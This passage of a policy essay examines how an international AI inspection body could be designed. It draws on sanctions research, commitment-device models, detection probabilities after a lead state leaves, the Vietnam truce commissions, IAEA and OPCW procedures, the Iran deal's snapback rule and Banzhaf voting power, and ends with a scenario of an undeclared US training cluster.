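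Martin examined 99 cases of sanctions after 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. This is the best evidence that a lead state gains credibility by visibly bearing costs, but she acknowledges its weaknesses. Her cost variable measures how expensive the leader's chosen strategy was, and she assumes that more expensive strategies are politically harder to abandon. Her estimates of how many countries would cooperate are also very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that extend down to a single country in every scenario she tabulates.

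The data also omit cases in which every government waited for another to lead and none imposed sanctions. That may be her article's most useful warning for an AI body. Four equal states might build a sturdier body than one lead state with three small partners would, but they might also wait for one another and never build it.

A lead state's threats against its partners can fail for domestic reasons. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) recounts that in 1982 the Reagan administration threatened a trade war to make its NATO allies join sanctions on the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. Meanwhile, American firms were lobbying Congress to soften the sanctions, and some members introduced bills to end them. According to *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, this suggested that Congress would not have supported a trade war. Partners would have the same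 doubt about a lead state whose chip makers wanted to keep selling to a violator.

In 115 cases from a data set covering 1914 to 1990, Drezner found that the cost to the leading state, as a share of its national product, had no significant effect on how far others cooperated. This does not flatly contradict the finding that a leader's costs attract partners, because Drezner measured cost differently and included earlier cases. But the two results together make it unsafe to assume that an AI body's lead state could win loyal partners just by spending more.

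Drezner's main result is that, without the support of an international organisation, more cooperation among the states imposing sanctions went with significantly smaller concessions from the target. He explains this by backsliding, meaning that partners join readily but later drop out, which gives the target good reason to wait. When an organisation supported the sanctions, more cooperation went with larger concessions. However, his coefficients imply that even with such support a large coalition does only slightly better than a state acting alone, and without it does much worse. These estimates are rough because only 10 of his 110 cases involved significant cooperation.

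The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union shows how partners can go back on their promises and leave the lead state to bear the cost longest. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina pledged to limit their own sales. A few days later the Soviets offered Argentina, a reluctant partner, 25% above the market price, and Argentina said it would not take part. Its withdrawal started the embargo's collapse, and Australia and then Canada began to sell more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

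If one lead state imposed nearly all the penalties for breaking an AI agreement, a violator would only have to judge how long that state would keep them up. If the penalty depended on several chip suppliers, the violator could offer the most reluctant of them a premium, as the Soviet Union did when it bought Argentine grain during the US embargo of 1980. An organisation can make such offers less attractive by compensating the supplier, as the sanctions coalition against Iraq did for Jordan and Turkey. It can also help governments justify sanctions at home. Drezner reports that Japan hesitated to impose sanctions on North Korea in 1993 and 1994 without UN backing, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. Organisations cannot stop all evasion. While UN sanctions on Serbia were in force, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week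 reportedly crossed between Serbia and Macedonia.

Newer data are more favourable to multilateral sanctions. In 1,325 cases from the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data set, which covers 1945 to 2005, multilateral efforts succeeded 56% of the time and unilateral ones 35%. Lead states that had stuck to their earlier sanctions also found partners more easily. This is a concern for any AI body led by a government with a habit of leaving international organisations, because partners would judge that government's promises by its record as well as by its financial contribution.

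### What a joining fee can reveal

Martin later modelled how the sacrifices required to join an institution can separate reliable members from unreliable ones. State A decides whether to join, state B decides whether to cooperate with it, and A then keeps or breaks its promise. In an invented example, breaking the promise is worth 10 to A, but the institution can impose a penalty of 4, which leaves 6. Keeping it is worth 8 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one. With the penalty, a reliable state keeps its promise because 8 is more than 6, but an unreliable state still breaks it. Martin calls such an institution a weak commitment device and thinks most real institutions are of this kind.

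If joining is free, both types join and B cannot tell them apart. Let b be what B gains from cooperation and d what it loses if A cheats. B then cooperates only if it thinks the chance that A is reliable is greater than

d / (b + d).

If being cheated hurts B four times as much as cooperation helps it, B needs to be more than 80% sure that the other side will keep its promise before it cooperates. Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence would presumably consider the harm from being cheated far greater, so they would need to be surer still.

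A joining fee changes this. An unreliable state may still find it worthwhile to join and cheat if the fee is below 6, and even a reliable state stays away if it is above 8. Only a fee between 6 and 8 attracts reliable states and keeps unreliable ones out, so B can trust any state that has paid it. Martin stresses that designers have to set the fee carefully, because a fee outside that range does harm.

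In the model, unequal contributions can make promises more credible, which is a reason for them apart from fairness. Suppose a small state's stakes are all a tenth of a large state's. The fee that tests whether the small state will keep its promise then lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Charging every member 0.7 would reveal nothing about the large state, while charging every member 7 would exclude all the small ones. A member's contribution is therefore informative only if it is proportional to what that member could gain by cheating. If the lead state covers nearly everything and the others pay 0.1 each, their membership reveals very little about whether they will keep their promises.

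Even the lead state's dues would probably be too low to screen out a state that means to cheat. At 40% of a $300 million budget, they would come to $120 million a year, far less than the cost of one leading training run. A government would only attempt a forbidden run if it expected to gain more than the run cost, so the dues would hardly matter to it. Paying them may still show that a state wants inspections to continue.

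Access is a better test of reliability than money, because granting it harms a cheater more than a reliable state. Suppose that opening its data centres does 2 units of harm to a reliable state, mostly through inconvenience and leaked secrets, but 7 to an unreliable state, because inspectors would probably spoil its plan. The reliable state still gains 6 overall by joining, while the unreliable one loses 1. (In Martin's own model, both types pay the same fee.) A chip register, monitored gates and permanent inspectors all work this way. So a member that pays little but opens everything gives better evidence that it will obey the rules than one that pays for the whole inspectorate and keeps its military sites closed.

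Martin reviews some cases in which joining an agreement worked mainly as a test. Jana von Stein studied the article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states agree to avoid certain currency restrictions. She found that it separated states that could easily comply from those that could not, and added hardly any constraint of its own. Election monitoring began as a signal that was hard to fake and quickly became a norm. Countries with no frontier laboratories could try the same by inviting inspectors before anybody suspects them. If enough did, refusing would begin to look suspicious.

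### When the largest contributor leaves

Inequality does most of its harm if the largest contributor leaves, or is itself the suspect. If each of n members has its own chance p of detecting a violation, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Three hypothetical bodies each have four members. In the first, a lead state has a 0.6 chance of detecting a violation and the others have 0.1 each. In the second, each member has a 0.265 chance. In the third, two rivals have 0.4 each and two smaller states have 0.1 each. All three bodies detect 71% of violations when every member contributes.

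| Who still contributes | One lead state | Four equal states | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four members | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All except one of the largest | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| All except one of the smallest | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All except two of the smallest | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

If a cheater gains G when the violation goes undetected and loses L when it is detected, cheating has no expected benefit as long as the probability of detection, P, is at least G / (G + L). That threshold is 0.5 when G and L are equal. In the body of equals, P stays above 0.5 after any one member leaves. In the body with a lead state, P falls to 0.27 if the lead state leaves, and a government that cheated could expect to escape detection nearly three times in four.

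The same fall occurs even if no member leaves when the lead state is the suspect, because nobody can count on a government to report itself. The body would catch a small member 68% of the time but the lead state only 27%. This is probably worse than the risk of exit, since it lasts as long as contributions stay unequal and concerns the member likely to have the most chips. Paying more to inspect others does not fix this and may hide it by making the overall figure look good.

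Equal shares are not always safer. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The body with a lead state drops below 0.5 about one year in ten. The equal body does so only if at least two members leave, which happens about one year in twenty. But if each member's chance of leaving rises above roughly 23%, the body with a lead state becomes safer, because one particular state is then more likely to stay than at least three out of four. It is also safer if the lead state is clearly more committed than its partners. One exit may also cause others, as Argentina's did, and this would most hurt a body that needs three of its four members.

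The example's most doubtful assumption is that members detect violations independently. Small members may rely on the lead state's satellite images, equipment or training. If half of each small state's chance of detection depends on this help, the three together would detect only 14% of violations after the lead state left. Errors in a shared chip registry would lower all the figures, including the 71%.

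The remaining members could try to make up the loss. To bring P back to 0.5, each of the three small states would have to raise its own chance from 0.1 to about 0.21. They could probably manage this over a few years, but a large site could finish a forbidden run in about a month.

Equal gains and losses may be too generous an assumption for AI. If a cheater gains twice as much from a secret run as it loses from the penalty, P has to reach 0.67. The body of equals still passes with all its members, but no longer passes if one leaves. A country that expects decisive military superiority from a forbidden run might put the gain at nine times the loss, and then all three bodies fail even with every member present.

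Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Wartime allies break their commitments about 25% of the time, according to research by Brett Ashley Leeds that Martin cites. If members of an AI body punished violators only 75% of the time, and an unpunished cheater kept its gain, the chance of being caught and punished would fall from 0.71 to 0.53 for the complete body. For the body with equal contributions and one member missing, it would be 0.45, below the threshold for deterrence. The 75% figure may be too pessimistic, because war is a harsher test than a trade penalty, but the example shows how easily unreliable punishment can remove a safe margin. The lead state's departure might also remove most of the penalty, because violators most fear losing access to its chips and markets. They would then face a smaller loss as well as a smaller chance of detection.

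The lead state's larger contribution gives it bargaining power. It can ask for lighter inspections of its own sites and hint that it will leave if the others refuse. In the example, its departure would lower the detection rate by 44 percentage points, while a small member's would lower it by only about 3. The small members may well give in, because a body that inspects the lead state more lightly still catches more violations elsewhere than a body without the lead state would.

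### Making the body harder to desert

Members could reduce this dependence in advance. A cash reserve would keep salaries paid for a time, but it cannot replace the analysts, satellites and informants that the lead state withdraws. In the example, the lead state's capacity gives a 0.6 chance of detection. To keep P at 0.5 after the exit, the body has to retain enough of that capacity to give a 0.31 chance, so it must own, or be able to buy, roughly half of what the lead state supplies.

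The founders could write terms into each gift that help protect the body if a member withdraws. The body would own donated equipment from the day it arrived, along with spare parts and the right to repair it. Seconded inspectors would finish their contracts even if their government withdrew. The body could also keep a second copy of its archive in another country and buy some satellite images from commercial firms in at least two others. Duplicate capacity looks wasteful in a normal year, and the lead state may object to paying for its own replacement. If it agrees, that is fairly strong evidence that it intends to stay, because it has given up some of its power to threaten withdrawal.

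With escrow, each member would deposit money with a third party, which would return it when the agreement ended or transfer it to the body if the member left early or broke the rules. In the model with the joining fee, a deposit of more than 3 would raise the total penalty from 4 to above 7, at which point even the unreliable state prefers to keep its promise. For a large AI developer, a deposit big enough to matter would run to billions of dollars. It would have to be held where the depositor could not freeze it, which rules out a New York bank for an American deposit and a Shanghai bank for a Chinese one.

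Heavier penalties can also drive states out, a point Martin takes from work by George Downs and David Rocke. If the benefits of cooperation fall sharply for a time while the penalties for a lapse remain severe, a state may do best to leave the institution entirely, and cooperation then collapses. A very large deposit could also deter honest governments that worry about a wrong finding. It therefore seems wiser for a state to forfeit its deposit in stages, losing a small part for paying late or briefly denying access, and all of it only for expelling inspectors or making a proven forbidden run.

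A period of notice would give the other members time to adjust, but only if the departing state's chips stay under inspection until it ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. A site with 100,000 chips could finish three runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. An AI agreement would need a longer period, long enough for the remaining members to replace the lost capacity. A government determined to cheat could still expel the inspectors on the first day, but it would then lose its deposit and give the others an early warning. A notice clause can achieve little more than that against a great power.

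The best way to handle a lead state that is also the suspect is to pair its contribution with another state's. If the United States and China each supplied a 0.4 chance of detection, the body would have a 0.51 chance of catching either one, compared with 0.27 when a single lead state is the suspect. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would provide this pairing through separate American and Chinese checks.

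The margin is thin, though, and if one rival left, the other would probably leave soon afterwards. The two small states together would then detect only 19% of violations, so the smaller members need real capacity of their own. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two powers stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them, likely within a couple of years. This is another reason third countries cannot safely remain token contributors.

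Smaller states could improve their position by negotiating together. In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, a small group of democracies forms a coalition before making a deal with the United States. Its members could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, close their markets to American AI, or stop their citizens from working on American projects. The plan suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up little. This would not be true of an inspectorate, which would ask the United States to open its most valuable laboratories to foreigners. The coalition would need threats it was prepared to carry out, and withholding chips would also hurt its own companies.

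Members could also use staged breaches to measure how much they depend on the largest contributor. For a few weeks each year, inspectors would look for the breaches without that state's staff, images and intelligence. If the inspectors found only a quarter of the breaches, the members would know how much capacity to buy before that state next threatened to leave.

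## From a suspicion to a finding: votes, vetoes and time

Detecting a violation deters nobody if a member can stop the case before anyone acts on it. A case usually begins with a signal, such as a satellite picture of a building that gives off too much heat. Somebody asks the host for an explanation and then for access, and inspectors visit and write a technical report. The members, or officials acting for them, then make a finding and choose a response. The government that took the picture can end the case by keeping the picture secret, and the host can always refuse to let inspectors in. Voting rules determine who else can stop the case.

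| Who can stop it? | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA | Draft US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | Three quarters of the council | The host, unless the board backs the inspectors | The US or China |
| Finding | More than a third of the council | Half of the board members who vote | The US or China |
| Penalty | Any permanent member of the Security Council, for UN sanctions | The same | The US or China, though a member may also act alone |

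### Truce teams that had to agree

Two truce commissions in Vietnam let any one member stop an investigation. The first, set up in 1954, had members from Canada, India and Poland. As Clemson University describes them, Canada was anti-communist, Poland communist and India neutral.

The ceasefire agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1954), let the commission adopt most recommendations by majority vote. Its three members had to be unanimous only on violations that might restart the war, such as one side's forces entering the other's zone. If they could not agree, they had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva Conference. Inspectors who disagreed each sent their own conclusions to the commission.

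The teams at ports and airfields, by contrast, acted only when all their members agreed, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*. This rarely happened quickly, so they could inspect a ship only after a potentially embarrassing incident was over. Both Vietnamese governments kept them away when illegal cargo arrived, and the teams never found anything. In June 1962 Canada and India did issue a majority report that found violations by both North and South, with Poland dissenting. By then a guerrilla war had begun, and the report did not stop it.

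The Paris agreement of January 1973 created a second commission, made up of Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland, with a stricter rule that its reports had to be unanimous. Members who disagreed could send their views to the parties, but these did not count as commission reports. The Government of Canada's *Operation GALLANT* records at least 18,000 reported violations in the first six months. The commission dealt with 1,081 complaints while Canada belonged to it, 95% of them from South Vietnam. The Polish or Hungarian officers often decided that South Vietnam was itself to blame and that no further investigation was needed, so the teams wrote few reports.

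Canada had expected trouble and joined for only 60 days, with a right to leave. It stayed longer but saw no improvement. It withdrew on 31 July 1973, and Iran took its place. Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973) quotes the minister as saying that a commission can help to police an agreement between parties who are genuinely reconciled, but "has no chance of enforcing an agreement".

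Majority voting would not have rescued the second commission, because its two communist and two anti-communist members would have tied. Both commissions did well at tasks the parties wanted done. The first oversaw the French withdrawal, and the second supervised the release of more than 32,000 prisoners in 60 days. Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025), in *Between Frustration and Success*, call the second a partial success because it helped the United States. That is a reasonable judgement of Canada's diplomacy, but it is little evidence that the commission worked well as a verifier.

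An AI inspection team would probably do no better if its American and Chinese members had to agree before opening a door. The 1954 text suggests a sounder rule, in which each inspector can take measurements without a colleague's consent and the team submits separate conclusions if its members disagree.

Requiring unanimity does less harm for permission to train than for permission to inspect. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese consent for both monitored training runs and challenge inspections, so either country can block a training run, but it can also block the inspection of a suspect.

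### Majorities in Vienna, vetoes in New York

The IAEA's board has 35 members and no vetoes, and it decides most matters by a simple majority of the votes cast. It has still moved slowly on Iran. The agency's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites dates from 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. The board's June 2025 resolution lists five earlier ones, the first from June 2020, that called on Iran to cooperate (IAEA, 2025).

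| Date | What the board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Called on Iran to explain the traces | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Called for full compliance and information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

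Russia and China voted against all five resolutions and lost each time. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the June 2025 finding followed a warning from the agency's head that inspectors could not establish whether Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. According to the resolution, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, the breach was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities, so the board did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. An AI body could likewise find a member in breach for refusing to explain missing chips, without establishing what the chips had computed.

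The finding came 12 days after the agency sent its members a damning report, but almost five years after the first of the earlier resolutions. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral needed a separate resolution, which came 454 days later. One member could not vote on the referral because it had not paid its dues, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*.

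Referral moved the case to a council where Russia and China do have vetoes. Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility". He may be right about sanctions, but the board could still record its judgement over the objections of two great powers, which the second truce commission could not do when Poland and Hungary objected.

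The board's votes did not bring the inspectors back either. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States joined in. After the November vote, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Iran had neither told the agency what had happened to the uranium nor let inspectors return to check. Israel might well have attacked without any finding. Even so, a government that has seen an attack come the day after a finding has a strong reason to obstruct the steps that lead to one. The draft AI agreement, which allows military strikes against violators, would create the same incentive.

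### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused do not vote. If both hold seats on the 41-member council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine of them do not.

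The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must then let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours (four and a half days), and inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate access to particular rooms. Inspectors have up to 84 hours on site and must finish their final report within 30 days of returning.

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled their challenge inspections on those under the convention, but their draft reverses the default. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless 31 members object, while either of two members can block one under the draft.

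No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused several members, including Russia, of violating the convention. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. If the request was an abuse, the council can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Governments have gentler options, such as asking for clarification or inviting the OPCW to their own territory, as Britain did after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018.

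Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile. An AI body could avoid this by making such visits routine. If its head chose a few undeclared industrial buildings at random in every large member state each year, a visit would not imply an accusation. The body could then add a suspected building without revealing which one it was.

### A deadline for access, and a veto turned round

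The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over inspectors' access to undeclared sites. Inspectors and Iran had 14 days from the request to agree on terms. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. The commission had eight members (Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union) and needed only five votes to decide, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes.

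Critics of the deal thought that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. Its defenders answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, and the IAEA did find particles at places that Iran had sanitised. A training run leaves no such residue, and within hours an operator can delete the logs, copy the weights to a drive and switch the chips to permitted work. A delay that nuclear inspectors could tolerate might therefore leave AI inspectors with almost no evidence.

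The deal handled sanctions more cleverly. A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, and Russia or China would probably have done so to protect Iran. Under the "snapback" rule, a participant in the deal could notify the council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted if another permanent member wanted them back.

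Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, so no veto was needed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The rule worked as its drafters intended, though Russia and China called the result invalid and Iran did not let the inspectors back into the bombed sites. When the United States tried to use the same rule in August 2020, most of the council refused to go along because the United States had already left the nuclear deal.

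An AI agreement could apply the idea to chip exports. If one member lodged a documented complaint against another, the accused member's right to buy advanced chips would lapse unless the council voted to renew that right. The threat would be much weaker against a country that makes its own chips than against one that imports them. A hostile member could also use a complaint to cut off an innocent buyer, so complaints should probably need support from the inspectorate's technical report.

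These procedures look very different beside the 29 days in which 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Procedure | Days | Number of such runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, from the team's arrival to access | up to 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Iran deal, from the request to access | up to 24 | 0.8 |
| Iran deal, from a formal complaint to restored sanctions | about 65 | 2.2 |
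| IAEA board, from finding Iran in breach to referral | 454 | 16 |
| IAEA board, from the June 2020 resolution to the finding | 1,819 | 63 |

The shortest route on paper takes 65 days, with 35 for the complaint and 30 in the Security Council. The three European governments opened the complaint stage in January 2020 but did not give notice until more than five years later.

### What a share of the votes is worth

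If members' votes are proportional to their financial contributions, a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change the result. Suppose A has 52% of the votes, as one member would in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, and B, C and D have illustrative shares of 20%, 15% and 13%. Under a simple majority, A decides alone, and B, C and D pay 48% of the cost but cannot change the result even if they vote together.

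A two-thirds rule should help them, and the Banzhaf index measures by how much. A member's score is the number of groups with enough votes to win that would lose if that member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

| Winning group | Votes | Members whose departure makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 72 | A and B |
| A, C | 67 | A and C |
| A, B, C | 87 | A |
| A, B, D | 85 | A and B |
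| A, C, D | 80 | A and C |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A appears six times in the last column, B and C twice each, and D never, for a total of ten. Their indices are therefore 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. A can no longer act alone, but it can still block any decision, because the other three together have only 48%. D pays 13% of the budget but can't affect any decision. A and D together have 65%, just short of two thirds, and any larger winning group that includes D would also win without it.

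Something similar happened to Luxembourg in the European Economic Community. From 1958 it had one vote of 17 in the Council of Ministers, and many decisions needed 12. The other five countries had four or two votes each, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. That number could never be 11, so Luxembourg's vote never made the difference.

The index is very sensitive to small changes, and it depends on whether the accused can vote.

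| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two thirds, after C gives D one percentage point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two thirds of the remaining votes, with A standing aside | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Majority of the remaining votes, with A standing aside | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When C gives D a single point, B gains power although its own share has not changed, because A can no longer win with C alone. Members would have good reason to haggle over fractions of a per cent that hardly affect the budget.

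The last two rows matter most for a finding against A. If A stands aside and the others need two thirds of the remaining 48 votes, C and D cannot reach it without B, so A would need only B's support to block the finding. Under a simple majority, any two of the three can make the finding. The drafters must also say "of the remaining votes". If the rule required a majority of all 100 votes, the other three could never reach it with 48, and A's standing aside would make no difference.

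Forethought adds a second condition for major decisions, that two thirds of the founding members also agree. There are nine founders, so six must agree and any four can block a decision. This gives small founders more influence than their investment alone would, but it makes it harder to reach a finding against any of them.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is wrong for rivals. If C always votes with A, A gains nothing from B's consent, whatever the table shows. The index can still identify a member like D before it signs.

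### A suspected cluster in a leading member's territory

Suppose a Chinese satellite photographs a building in Nevada that is missing from the register and has enough cooling for 100,000 chips. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations has been going on inside for ten days and has 19 days left. The times below are invented, and they assume that the United States eventually cooperates and that the burden-sharing body takes as long to agree on a visit as the Iran deal allowed for its first stage of talks.

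| Days after the picture | Burden-sharing | Unified command | One inspectorate, political council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts have checked the picture | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The visit has authorisation | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Inspectors have secured the records | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| The technical report is ready | 35 | 18 | 18 |
| The body makes a finding | No joint finding | 19 | 32 |

In the burden-sharing body, China asks to send its own team, and the Chinese and American governments argue about who may come and what they may see. The team arrives two days after the run has ended and finds chips doing permitted work. Chinese and American experts then write separate reports. Other members must decide which to believe, and China may not want to show them its best satellite pictures. If China is convinced of a violation, it will most likely resume its own training, which it can do without a vote.

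Under unified command, the head orders the visit on the fifth day and the inspectors have the records three days later, 11 days before the run ends. The head also makes the finding alone, which is quick but leaves one official exposed to pressure from the largest contributor. In April 2002, for example, the members of the OPCW dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, after the United States demanded his removal. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. The head of an AI body would need a fixed term and a rule that no member under investigation can propose or vote on a dismissal.

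The third body has one inspectorate and a political council. The visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object within 12 hours, with the United States and China not voting, so it starts as quickly as under unified command. The inspectors send their report to every member at the same time, so no one can edit or suppress it. The council then takes two weeks to decide on the finding. The result comes nearly two weeks after the run would have ended, but it has the backing of the governments that will have to carry out any penalty.

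Even the fastest finding arrives on the day the run finishes, so to stop the run, somebody must be able to order a pause before anyone has proved a violation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can already pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. An AI body could extend that power to undeclared clusters and let the order lapse after 30 days unless the council confirmed it. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the council would not have to argue about what the operator intended.

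If the United States refuses entry, none of the three bodies can get in, and their rules can only determine how soon the refusal has consequences. If refusing entry for three days counted as a breach in itself, the inspectorate could report it on the eighth day, and the council could act without waiting for proof of a run. Members should agree on the first penalties in advance, because otherwise they would spend the remaining 11 days choosing them.

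The time available also depends on how many chips the site has. With 10,000 chips the same run takes about 290 days, so even the Iran deal's 24 days would leave plenty of time. But 100,000 chips can reach the draft's much lower limit in seven hours, before any committee could meet, so the evidence would have to come from inspectors already on site or from records that the operator cannot delete.

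### Whether great powers should have a veto

A great power without a veto may leave if it loses a vote. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's justification for seizing Manchuria. Only Japan voted against, and a party to the dispute could not block the report. Japan's delegates walked out, and their government gave notice of withdrawal the next month. Japan kept Manchuria. If the United States or China left an AI body in the same way, inspectors would lose access to a large share of the world's AI chips.

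The opposite danger is that a member with a veto is never found in breach. Such a member can train what it likes at a site that nobody else may enter, while the body certifies that smaller countries are complying. Other governments would then have less reason to keep their own promises. If the United States and China could each block a case, the absence of findings might also give both of them false comfort, since it would be weak evidence that the other was complying.

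Some evidence suggests that great powers can accept not having a formal veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives no member a veto. Russia stayed in the OPCW after failing to win re-election to its Executive Council in 2023. But the three countries accepted a rule that nobody has ever used against them, and the American law that implements the convention in effect keeps a national veto, because it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

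Members could allow a veto over penalties but not over visits or findings, which is in effect how the IAEA and the Security Council work. A great power could then block penalties against itself but could not stop the body from publishing what inspectors saw. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only where they volunteer, so the United States and China have never risked a finding like the one against Iran. Third countries could still act on a published finding without the Security Council's permission. The Dutch government, for example, could use it to justify stopping exports of lithography machines to the violator.
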